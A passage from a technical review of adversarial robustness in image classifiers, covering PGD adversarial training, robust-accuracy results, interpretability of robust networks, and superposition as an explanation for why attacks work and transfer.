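Besides intervening on a vulnerable network, researchers can train a second network to resist PGD and compare the two. If the attack works through particular neurons, the resistant network should lack them, activate them less under attack, or give them less influence on the logits. Zhang and colleagues did find that attacks changed activations far less in an adversarially trained VGG-16 than in an ordinary one. But training adjusts every weight, so the two networks will differ in many ways, some of which may be unrelated to resisting attacks.

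### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low on benign images. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that keep the loss low on the worst image an attacker can reach:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which PGD approximates. The minimum outside is the training. In each round, the program attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

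```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
    repeat K times:
        δ ← result of one PGD step that raises L(θ, x + δ, y)
    change θ to lower L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

The last line treats δ as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

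A linear classifier shows what this objective rewards. Suppose that the classifier computes w · x + b and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, an l-infinity attack can shift the result by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With y = +1 or −1 for the true class, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

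so every unit of weight carries a cost proportional to ε.

Suppose one conspicuous pixel is 0.5 above mid-grey for one class and 0.5 below it for the other, while 100 faint pixels differ from mid-grey by only 0.02, in the same direction as the conspicuous one. A classifier with a weight of 1 on every pixel gives the first class a score of 0.5 + 100 × 0.02 = 2.5. An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers that score by 101 × 0.1 = 10.1, which flips the label. If the classifier uses only the conspicuous pixel, the attack lowers its score from 0.5 to 0.4, and the label stays correct.

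Ignoring the faint pixels lowers accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. If the conspicuous pixel is misleading in 5% of images, the classifier that uses all the pixels still gets those images right, because 2 − 0.5 is positive, but the robust classifier gets them wrong. The robust classifier's accuracy is 95% with or without an attack, while an attack reduces the other classifier's accuracy from 100% to zero.

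### Robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks in 2017 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The table sets their results under the strongest attacks they tried beside the top leaderboard results in 2026:

| Year of result | Images | l-infinity limit | Test | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on benign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST | 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 98.8% |
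| 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| 2026 | ImageNet | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The 2026 figure for CIFAR-10 comes from RobustBench as of April and is for a WideResNet-94-16, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed first in June. The ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and is for Swin-L, a transformer, with an addition called MeanSparse.

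MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by removing small deviations of its neurons' activations from their average. On CIFAR-10 it seemed to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network, so the attacker evidently doesn't need those small deviations. The ImageNet record was measured only with AutoAttack and could also shrink under an adaptive attack.

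The leaderboard may also omit stronger networks, since its newest entry dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points after training a very large transformer on web-scale image data. The leaderboard's best figure at the time was about 59.6%, so this network would score roughly 71%.

Robust networks are still less accurate on benign images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The best ordinary networks of any architecture reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, so a user who doesn't expect attacks loses considerable accuracy by choosing a robust network.

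Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so adversarial training with seven steps per weight update takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training on the same images. The leading CIFAR-10 network also used 300 million synthetic images.

Some adversarial training methods save compute by generating each attack in a single step, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that failed this way in about half its runs. With a safeguard added, none of its four runs failed, and a small ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Only one result in the paper's comparison was better, and it came from multi-step training that used several times as much compute.

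### Gradients that resemble the image

In the linear example, the gradient of the result with respect to the image is w. It covers all 101 pixels for the ordinary classifier, but only the single pixel that a person would notice for the robust one. Something similar happens in deep networks. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) report in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up visually with the parts of an image that people consider important. Gradients of ordinary networks look more like noise.

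*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to rank networks by robustness without attacking them. The method reduces each image and its gradient to edge maps and measures how well the maps match. The tests covered 38 image classifiers and image-text models and used unlabelled public images. Given two comparable models, the score identified the one that was more robust under PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the positions of the gradient values made the ranking much worse, so the match depends on where the gradient is large.

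This is good evidence that robust networks tend to have structured gradients, but the structure could be a by-product of robust training. Noack and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training networks to have recognisable gradients and then attacking them. They added two terms to the ordinary loss:

L − λ₁ cos(g, m) + λ₂‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the image, m is a target map, and the λs weight the terms. The first added term turns the gradient towards the map, and the second keeps the gradient small. Most of the maps came from an adversarially trained network. To make them clearer, the team averaged the gradient over 50 noisy copies of each image and removed small values.

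The results for CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 show how much the source of the maps mattered:

| Training | Accuracy on benign images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.01% |
| Small gradients only | 85.41% | 2.51% |
| Maps from a robust network, pixels scrambled | 85.70% | 1.87% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 1.84% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 14.25% |
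| Adversarial training, l2 limit of 80/255 | 90.34% | 25.37% |

Scrambling a map rearranges its values without changing them, and doing so removed nearly all the benefit, so the arrangement of the gradient matters as well as its size. Even the best maps gave little more than half the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and their accuracy on benign images was lower.

The maps from an ordinary network count against the idea that interpretability itself gives robustness. According to Noack and colleagues, these maps sometimes picked out sensible features, such as a bird's head and neck, but they worked no better than scrambled ones. The successful maps may have helped because they gave the new network information about which pixels a robust network relies on.

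Noack and colleagues argue that more than copying was involved, because averaging the robust network's gradients raised accuracy under attack from 8.2% to 14.25%. But averaging could also show more accurately what the robust network uses, so the gain could still come from copying. Testing with maps drawn by people would separate the two explanations. The accuracies are averages over three restarts, not the share of images that withstood all three, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower.

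### Robust networks and human judgement

If robust networks relied on the same features as people, the two should also agree about difficult images, and some experiments suggest that they do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which people judged images designed to make an ordinary and a robust network disagree, and tended to agree with the robust one. Images optimised to change a robust network's output can also change what people report seeing, which ordinary PGD perturbations seldom do.

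Reznik and colleagues compared four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with PGD. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers labelled differently, each with high confidence. One might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture.

On pictures made so that two classifiers would give opposite answers, each of the four classifiers matched an individual person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. A person must agree with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the pair's average agreement is always 50%, and the gap between these figures is partly a result of the test's design. The result does show that people did not consistently side with any of the four classifiers.

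A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be hard for robust networks, and the study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to human judgement. It does show that a network can resist small perturbations and still separate lions from retrievers differently than people do. A network whose gradient looks recognisable may therefore not use the features a person would.

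### Filters that stay silent

Gradients describe the whole network at once. Mądry and colleagues also looked at individual filters in their MNIST networks, which were small enough to inspect. The first layer has 32 filters. Two robust networks, trained from different random weights, each used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

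max(0, αx − β)

A thresholding filter outputs zero for every pixel below its threshold, so changes that stay below it have no effect. Later layers can combine two thresholds into something close to a switch. For example, max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.6) is 0 for a black pixel (x = 0) and 0.2 for a white one (x = 1). If an attacker raises the black pixel to 0.3 and lowers the white one to 0.7, the outputs are still 0 and 0.2.

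Thresholding would explain why so many activations in a robust network might stay at zero under attack. But it suits MNIST unusually well, because most of the pixels are nearly black or nearly white. In a colour photograph, a threshold that blocked an attack could also erase the differences between a diamondback's scales.

Mądry and colleagues then built these traits into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. The traits may still help in a network whose other weights have adapted to them, but they aren't enough by themselves. A researcher who had only compared the two original networks could easily have concluded that the traits explained the robustness.

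### Gates in a linear feature network

In an ordinary network, a ReLU both determines whether a neuron is on and passes on its value, which makes it hard to tell how an attack propagates through the network. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, studied a design that separates these two functions. A feature network takes the image and determines which gates are open. A value network sends a constant input through the open gates to produce the logits, so an attacker can change the label only by changing the gates.

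The feature network is entirely linear, so each gate depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, E · x + p, and opens when that sum is positive. The images where the sum is zero form a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and the distance of an image from it is

d = |E · x + p| / ‖E‖₂

Rao and colleagues trained networks with four fully connected layers of 128 gates on MNIST, with and without 40-step PGD attacks at a perturbation limit of 0.3. In the adversarially trained network, images lay farther from many of the gates' boundaries, and attacks flipped the gates less often. The typical distance to a boundary was as high as about 3.5, compared with about 0.9 in the ordinary network.

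Distance isn't the only thing that protects a gate from an l-infinity attack. The attack can change the sum by ε‖E‖₁, so, leaving aside the limits on pixel values, it can flip the gate if

d < ε‖E‖₁ / ‖E‖₂

Suppose an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.3. If a gate's weights are spread evenly over all 784 pixels, the attack can flip the gate from a distance of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so a gate at distance 3.5 is within reach. If all the weight is on one pixel, the maximum distance is only 0.3. Concentrated weights, like those in Mądry and colleagues' filters, can therefore protect a gate as effectively as distance.

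A more serious problem with this comparison is that the robust fully connected network classified only 66.4% of benign digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for the ordinary one. Its boundaries may lie far from the images partly because it no longer makes distinctions needed to recognize digits. When Rao and colleagues disabled the gates with the largest typical distances, the robust network's accuracy under attack fell sharply. Its accuracy on benign images also fell, so these gates seem to matter for classification in general.

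Their convolutional networks make a better comparison, because both classify benign digits well. For these, the team measured how far the open gates for one digit overlap with those for another, as a percentage of the gates open for either. The overlaps below are averages over the ten pairs among the digits 0 to 4:

| Convolutional network | Accuracy, benign | Accuracy, PGD | Gate overlap, benign | Gate overlap, attacked |
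|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 0.05% | 70.7% | 81.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 97.5% | 78.9% | 76.5% | 79.7% |

Rao and colleagues emphasise that an attack raises the overlap much more in the ordinary network, by 10.5 points on these averages compared with 3.2 in the robust one. They conclude that a robust network keeps the gates for different classes apart during an attack. Yet the two networks end up with almost the same overlap, and the robust one still classifies most of the images correctly, so a high overlap can't be the cause of the errors. The larger rise in the ordinary network might cause them, or it might only be a result of the attack succeeding there and mostly failing in the robust network.

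The same objection applies to their visualisations. Starting from a blank image, they searched for an input that would open and close the gates in the pattern typical of a class. For benign images, the robust network gave sharper digits than the ordinary one. For attacked images, its patterns still gave something like the original digit, while the ordinary network's gave noise. This suggests that the robust network's features are easier to interpret, but its patterns for attacked images come mainly from images it classified correctly, while the ordinary network's come almost entirely from errors. Weakening the attack on the ordinary network until it fooled the same share of images as the attack on the robust one would make the comparison fairer.

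### Separating robustness from other differences

Accuracy and capacity can both distort a comparison of neurons. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, training failed and each network gave every image the same label. No attack can change the output of such a network, and its neurons would look stable, but studying them would not show how to resist an attack while still recognising digits.

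On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on benign images from 92.7% to 79.4% in a standard-width network, but only from 95.2% to 87.3% in a network with layers ten times as wide. Comparing networks of different widths could therefore lead researchers to mistake an effect of capacity for an effect of robustness.

The comparison also depends on which attacked images the networks receive. If both receive images made to fool the ordinary network, the robust network faces an attack designed for different weights. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of such images correctly, almost as many as without an attack, so they would have been a weak test of its neurons. If each network receives images made to fool it, the two are compared on different images. Running both comparisons would at least show which differences depend on the choice of images.

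Studying the snake attack also requires matching neurons between the original and robust networks. Adversarial training changes InceptionV1's weights, so neuron 55 in a layer of the robust version may not detect what neuron 55 detects in the original. Researchers could start both versions from the same trained weights and save copies of one as it becomes robust. If the blue neurons lost their influence on the vine snake logit just as the attack began to fail, they would be worth testing. Researchers could put those neurons' old activations back into the robust network during an attack and check whether it again classifies the diamondback as a vine snake. Other neurons from the same layer would serve as a control.

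## Superposition: why attacks activate unrelated features

Superposition is one possible explanation for why an attack on a snake photograph would activate neurons for spider legs or blue birds. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some features must have overlapping directions, so strengthening one changes the signal later layers receive for the others. An attacker could then push a network towards "vine snake" by activating any feature that overlaps with it.

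Two research groups have tested this idea, mostly in models small enough for them to measure the overlap exactly. They present good evidence that superposition can make a network easy to fool, but there is much weaker evidence that it is the main reason ordinary image classifiers fail.

### Features that share directions

Work on superposition usually assumes that a layer's activations h are roughly a sum of features:

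h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is in the image, and vᵢ is its direction, with a length of 1. A later layer reads feature j by measuring how far h extends in the direction vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to vⱼ.

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than d features, some of them must interfere. This interference does little harm on ordinary images if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero in any one image, because overlapping features then seldom appear together. Stevinson and colleagues also require that a decoder can approximately recover each feature's activation, since otherwise any layer that discards information would count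 as superposition.

Gorton and Lewis explain how an attacker can make small overlaps add up. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the network subtracts 0.2 from the feature's measured activation to suppress interference. An ordinary photograph that activates five of the others at 0.3 each produces interference of 0.15, which the subtraction removes. An attack that raises all 100 by 0.05 each produces interference of 0.5. After the subtraction, the feature appears to be active at 0.3, although nothing in the image resembles it.

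The false activations then become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit further overlaps. Gorton and Lewis think this would also explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The features a perturbation activates may have nothing in common except their overlap with the features the attacker wants to change.

### Four classes in two dimensions

A classifier with four classes and two dimensions is enough to produce such an error. It receives an amount of evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. It compresses the four amounts into two numbers:

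h = (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄)

It then scores each class by reading h in that class's direction.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Benign evidence | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign score | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Attacked evidence | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Attacked score | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.42 | −0.44 |
| Attacked score with four dimensions | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |

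The attack changes each amount by at most 0.04. Class 1 still has the most evidence, so the correct answer is unchanged, but the network outputs class 2. Changing only the evidence for classes 1 and 2 would have left their scores at 0.46 and 0.44, and the attack would have failed. It succeeds because class 3 points in the opposite direction from class 1, so evidence for class 3 lowers class 1's score.

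Setting the evidence for class 3 back to zero after the attack restores the correct label, even though the error is between classes 1 and 2. The rise in class 3 is therefore more than a by-product of the attack. The attack raises the margin of class 2 over class 1 from −0.10 to 0.02, and the restoration lowers it to −0.02, so R is 0.04/0.12, or one third. In this network, an unrelated feature contributes as much to the error as either of the two related ones.

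With four dimensions, each class can have its own direction, and the error disappears. An attacker can still change the network's prediction, but only by changing the evidence enough that class 2 has the most. With an l-infinity limit of ε, the attack raises the margin by 3ε in the compressed network and by 2ε in the four-dimensional one. The compressed network's prediction therefore changes once ε passes 0.033, although class 2 has the most evidence only once ε passes 0.05. Attacks with ε between these two values work only because of the compression.

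### Deriving the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied a larger version of this task, with up to 90 classes. Their network is linear. It compresses the input with one set of weights, h = Wₑx, and computes each class's logit with another, z_c = w_c · h. To turn class j into class k, the attacker wants to increase z_k − z_j as much as possible within an l2 limit. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so the increase is

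(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as the other vector. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

In the four-class example, the formula gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). The best attack therefore changes the evidence for all four classes by the same magnitude, although only two are involved in the error. (In the table, the evidence for class 4 is already zero and can't fall further.) With four dimensions, the formula gives (−1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves the evidence for the unrelated classes unchanged.

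The team then used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, to check whether PGD finds these perturbations. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random perturbations.

This match is limited evidence because, in a linear network, the gradient that PGD follows is itself a weighted sum of the vectors Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), one for each wrong class k. If one wrong class is much more probable than the others, PGD moves almost entirely along that class's vector. The formula also applies to a network with no interference, where it gives zeros for the unrelated classes. Attacks without the exact gradient are a slightly better test. In the network with 90 classes, a method that estimates the gradient from the network's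 outputs had a similarity of 0.79, and Square Attack, which searches at random, had 0.55.

Removing the compression tests the theory more directly. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy with a limit of 0.2:

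| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain why the network with eight classes in two dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while the one with ten classes in five dimensions had 87.2%. More classes could make the task harder even without superposition, because the gap between the two leading classes tends to shrink, but here the network with more classes was more robust.

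In another experiment, one class's direction was kept at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's evidence unchanged. This shows that an attack on this network changes an unrelated feature only if that feature overlaps with the features the attack must change.

### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Superposition may also explain why images made to fool one network often fool others. Suppose that a second network swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4, so that class 3 is opposite class 2. This network also classifies the benign evidence correctly. But the attacked evidence gives h = (0.46, 0.40), which the network still classifies as class 1, because the extra evidence for class 3 that completed the attack on the first network weakens the attack on the second.

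If the second network had instead rotated all four directions together, the attack would have worked equally well, because rotation doesn't change the angles between the classes. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for their linear networks and argue that attacks transfer when two networks have similar angles between their features.

The team tested this by changing which kinds of evidence tend to occur together in the training data. Features that often occur together interfere with each other more often, so training favours placing them where the interference does the least harm. For each kind of data, the team trained ten networks from different random weights and compared all 45 pairs. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a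 ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

Large networks trained on the same photographs may also arrive at similar arrangements. This would fit with Nakka and Alahi's success in fooling 16 convolutional networks with images designed to change neurons in VGG-16. But the arrangement may depend on how much a network still confuses its classes. Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of photographs. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the order of its classes then varied randomly between runs. If the arrangement does depend on this confusion, attacks that exploit the final layer should transfer less well between networks that rarely confuse their classes, which would be worth testing.

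### Interference in real image classifiers

For photographs, nobody can write down the evidence for each class, so the team compared two sets of numbers for each attack. The first records how much the perturbation pushes each class's logit, according to the gradient of that logit with respect to the image. The second is the prediction from the final layer's weights:

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

Here, s is the source class and t is the target class. The comparison excludes both, because any successful attack has to raise the target relative to the source.

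All the networks had an added bottleneck, a narrow layer just before the logits. They were vision transformers, except for a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on STL-10, which has too few labelled photographs to train a transformer. The correlation between predicted and measured side effects, which falls on CIFAR-10 as the bottleneck widens, also fell on three other sets of images. All the figures are for a perturbation limit of 2/255:

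| Images | Classes | Narrowest bottleneck | Correlation | Widest bottleneck | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 0.61 | 100 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 40 | 0.52 | 200 | 0.33 |

The transformer with two dimensions classified only 58.7% of benign CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its behaviour might have resulted from poor training. Results from a ResNet-50 make this less likely, because its accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2% at every width and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

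The high correlations show that the final layer's weights help predict which unrelated classes an attack will affect, but not that these side effects make the network easier to fool. With only two dimensions, an attack that moves towards one class will almost inevitably move towards or away from most of the others.

The team's measurements are evidence against a larger role for the final layer. On CIFAR-10, widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on benign images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. If overlap were the main weakness, the wider network should have been much harder to attack. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, about 15% withstood it in the wider network, compared with 20% in the narrower one.

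Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with width. Their reading is fair, but the figures also mean that removing most of the interference at the end of the network did little to stop PGD. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, or the attack may work in some other way.

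A network can also compress its classes without a built-in bottleneck. The team trained transformers with increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The final representation had 384 dimensions, but the number needed to account for 95% of its variation fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that this common training technique may create vulnerabilities. However, the correlation measures only the pattern of an attack's side effects, not whether the attacks became more successful.

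InceptionV1 computes its 1,000 logits from 1,024 channel averages, so its final layer has enough dimensions to represent the classes without overlap, unlike that of ResNet-18, which has only 512 dimensions for the same 1,000 classes. Training may have made the classes overlap anyway, and InceptionV1's earlier layers may represent far more features than they have neurons. Checking this would require a list of those features, which nobody has.

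### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis asked whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness also affects superposition. Their toy model doesn't classify anything. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

The researchers controlled superposition by varying how many features were present at a time in the training data. When all 100 features are usually present, interference between them increases the model's error, so training favors representing only some of them. When features are sparse, the model can represent more of them in the same space. The researchers trained 30 models on data ranging from all features present to only 10% present at a time, and estimated how many features each model represented per dimension.

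Models with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to an attack on their reconstructions. Vulnerability dropped at one point, where the features were arranged in opposite pairs, like classes 1 and 3 in the four-class example. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has fewer small effects to add up.

Changing the data to control superposition also changes the inputs the models are tested on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with more superposition look more robust, since inputs with fewer active features give an attack fewer ReLUs to use. If so, superposition reduces robustness by more than they measured.

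They then trained the models on a mixture of benign and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones did, and in a pair the researchers examined closely, the average interference between features was half as large. Some of the models trained this way were more robust than their number of features would suggest, so the features' arrangement seems to matter as well as their number. Stevinson and colleagues make the same point with two networks that each represent three classes in the same two dimensions. An attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves class 3 unchanged in one network but changes it strongly in the other.

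Gorton and Lewis used single-step gradient attacks both in training and in the main tests, which is a concern because networks trained on such attacks can fail against PGD. They added noise to reduce problems with the gradient, and a model with one ReLU layer is less prone to these problems than a deep network, but a multi-step test would still have been better.

### Sparse autoencoders and what their loss measures

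In a real classifier, no one knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure of superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations with a large set of candidate features. An encoder computes the feature activations f from h, and a decoder rebuilds h from them:

f = max(0, Ah + c)

ĥ = Df + d

Training adjusts the weights A and D and the constants c and d to make ĥ as close to h as possible. To keep f sparse, it either penalises the total activation or keeps only the k largest features on. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer. If the method works well, each direction corresponds to one feature, even if the network's own neurons each respond to several.

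Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on activations from four stages of ResNet18 networks, which had been trained to withstand l2 attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition, since overlapping features should be harder to separate. They could think of no other change in a network that would lower the reconstruction loss.

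The autoencoder's loss may be lower on the robust network because that network represents fewer features. Suppose an autoencoder can use eight features at a time. If an image activates 20 features in the ordinary network, the autoencoder has to leave out 12, even if all 20 are at right angles and don't interfere. If the robust network ignores ten of those features, the autoencoder leaves out only two and its loss falls. Robust networks do tend to ignore some useful detail. To test this explanation, we could compare the autoencoder with a method that compresses activations without looking for sparse features. If that method also worked better on robust networks, the lower loss would be weak evidence about superposition.

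Gorton and Lewis also counted the features that were active on 100,000 benign images and on attacked ones:

| Part of ResNet18 | Benign | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD increased the number of active features by a factor of 2.8, while the one-step attack barely changed it. This is consistent with PGD fooling the network by activating many interfering features. But the count doesn't show whether the extra features overlap with the target class, or whether the misclassification depends on them.

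The autoencoder could also inflate the number of active features. If it was trained only on benign images, it may need many features to approximate an activation unlike any in its training data. PGD's steps after the label flips may also make all the activations larger, which would turn on features that were just below their threshold. Counting the active features when the label flips and again at the end of the attack would show how many the later steps added.

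Stevinson and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder preserves an attack. They replaced the activations of one layer in a CLIP vision transformer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network as usual. In the early and middle layers they tested, the attack still fooled the network on 98% to 99% of images, so the features must have retained most of what caused the errors. In the last layer, the reconstruction corrected the predictions for 11% of the attacked images but made them wrong for 14% of the benign ones.

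### Fragile patterns as a rival explanation

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) proposed that networks learn patterns that predict the class of ordinary photographs but can be reversed by small changes. On this view, an attacker doesn't need to exploit confusion between features, because changing these patterns changes evidence that is valid in ordinary photographs.

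Gorton and Lewis describe the main experiment behind this account, in which researchers attack each training image until a network gives it a particular wrong label, then store the image with that label. Nearly all the new labels would look wrong to a person, yet a second network trained only on these images learns to classify ordinary photographs correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that are informative about the classes.

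Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this result too, because an attack that exploits interference also activates features the network normally uses. The four-class example partly supports them. There, the attack raises the evidence for both class 2 and class 3. A second network trained on such inputs with the label "class 2" could learn something true from the added evidence for class 2 and something false from the added evidence for class 3. The experiment shows that perturbations contain useful patterns, but it doesn't rule out that they contain other things as well.

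Fragile patterns can produce adversarial examples without superposition, as they do in the linear classifier from the discussion of adversarial training. That classifier adds up 100 faint pixels, each of which is real evidence for the class, and an attacker reverses all of them at once. This doesn't meet Stevinson and colleagues' definition of superposition, because nobody could recover the separate pixels from their sum. The four-class network has no fragile patterns and fails only because of interference. A real classifier may well have both fragile patterns and interference.

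Stevinson and colleagues accept this limit, writing that their experiments establish that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which could be interference in a small, crowded network and something else in a large one. Gorton and Lewis go further and seriously consider that superposition may be the primary cause. They admit they can't test this in real classifiers, because they can't change superposition there without changing much else.

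The two accounts make different predictions about individual features. If a feature that an attack activates is a fragile pattern, it should also help predict the target class in unaltered photographs. If it contributes through interference, it should push the network towards the target class even though it is no more common in photographs of that class than in others. A researcher could check both predictions for the blue neurons in the snake attack, using public photographs and weights.

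### Whether neurons are the right unit

If features are directions shared among many neurons, a list of strongly activated neurons may poorly describe what an attack does. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as Chan (2024) explains in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. For example, a neuron can be polysemantic because features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons.

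Two neurons can represent two features with directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The features don't interfere, because their directions are at right angles, but each neuron responds to both. An attack that raises only the first feature therefore changes both neurons' activations. A researcher who had named the second neuron after the second feature would wrongly conclude that the attack had also affected that unrelated feature.

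In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reopened the dispute over how common such neurons are, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which used the network's neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a leading example of polysemanticity. The neuron now appears to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

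Cammarata also revisits a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The original paper assumed that later neurons would recover the car from this combination, but the essay says none of them uses it. The essay attributes most apparent polysemanticity to gradual growth, in which a neuron starts with one job and gains related ones during training.

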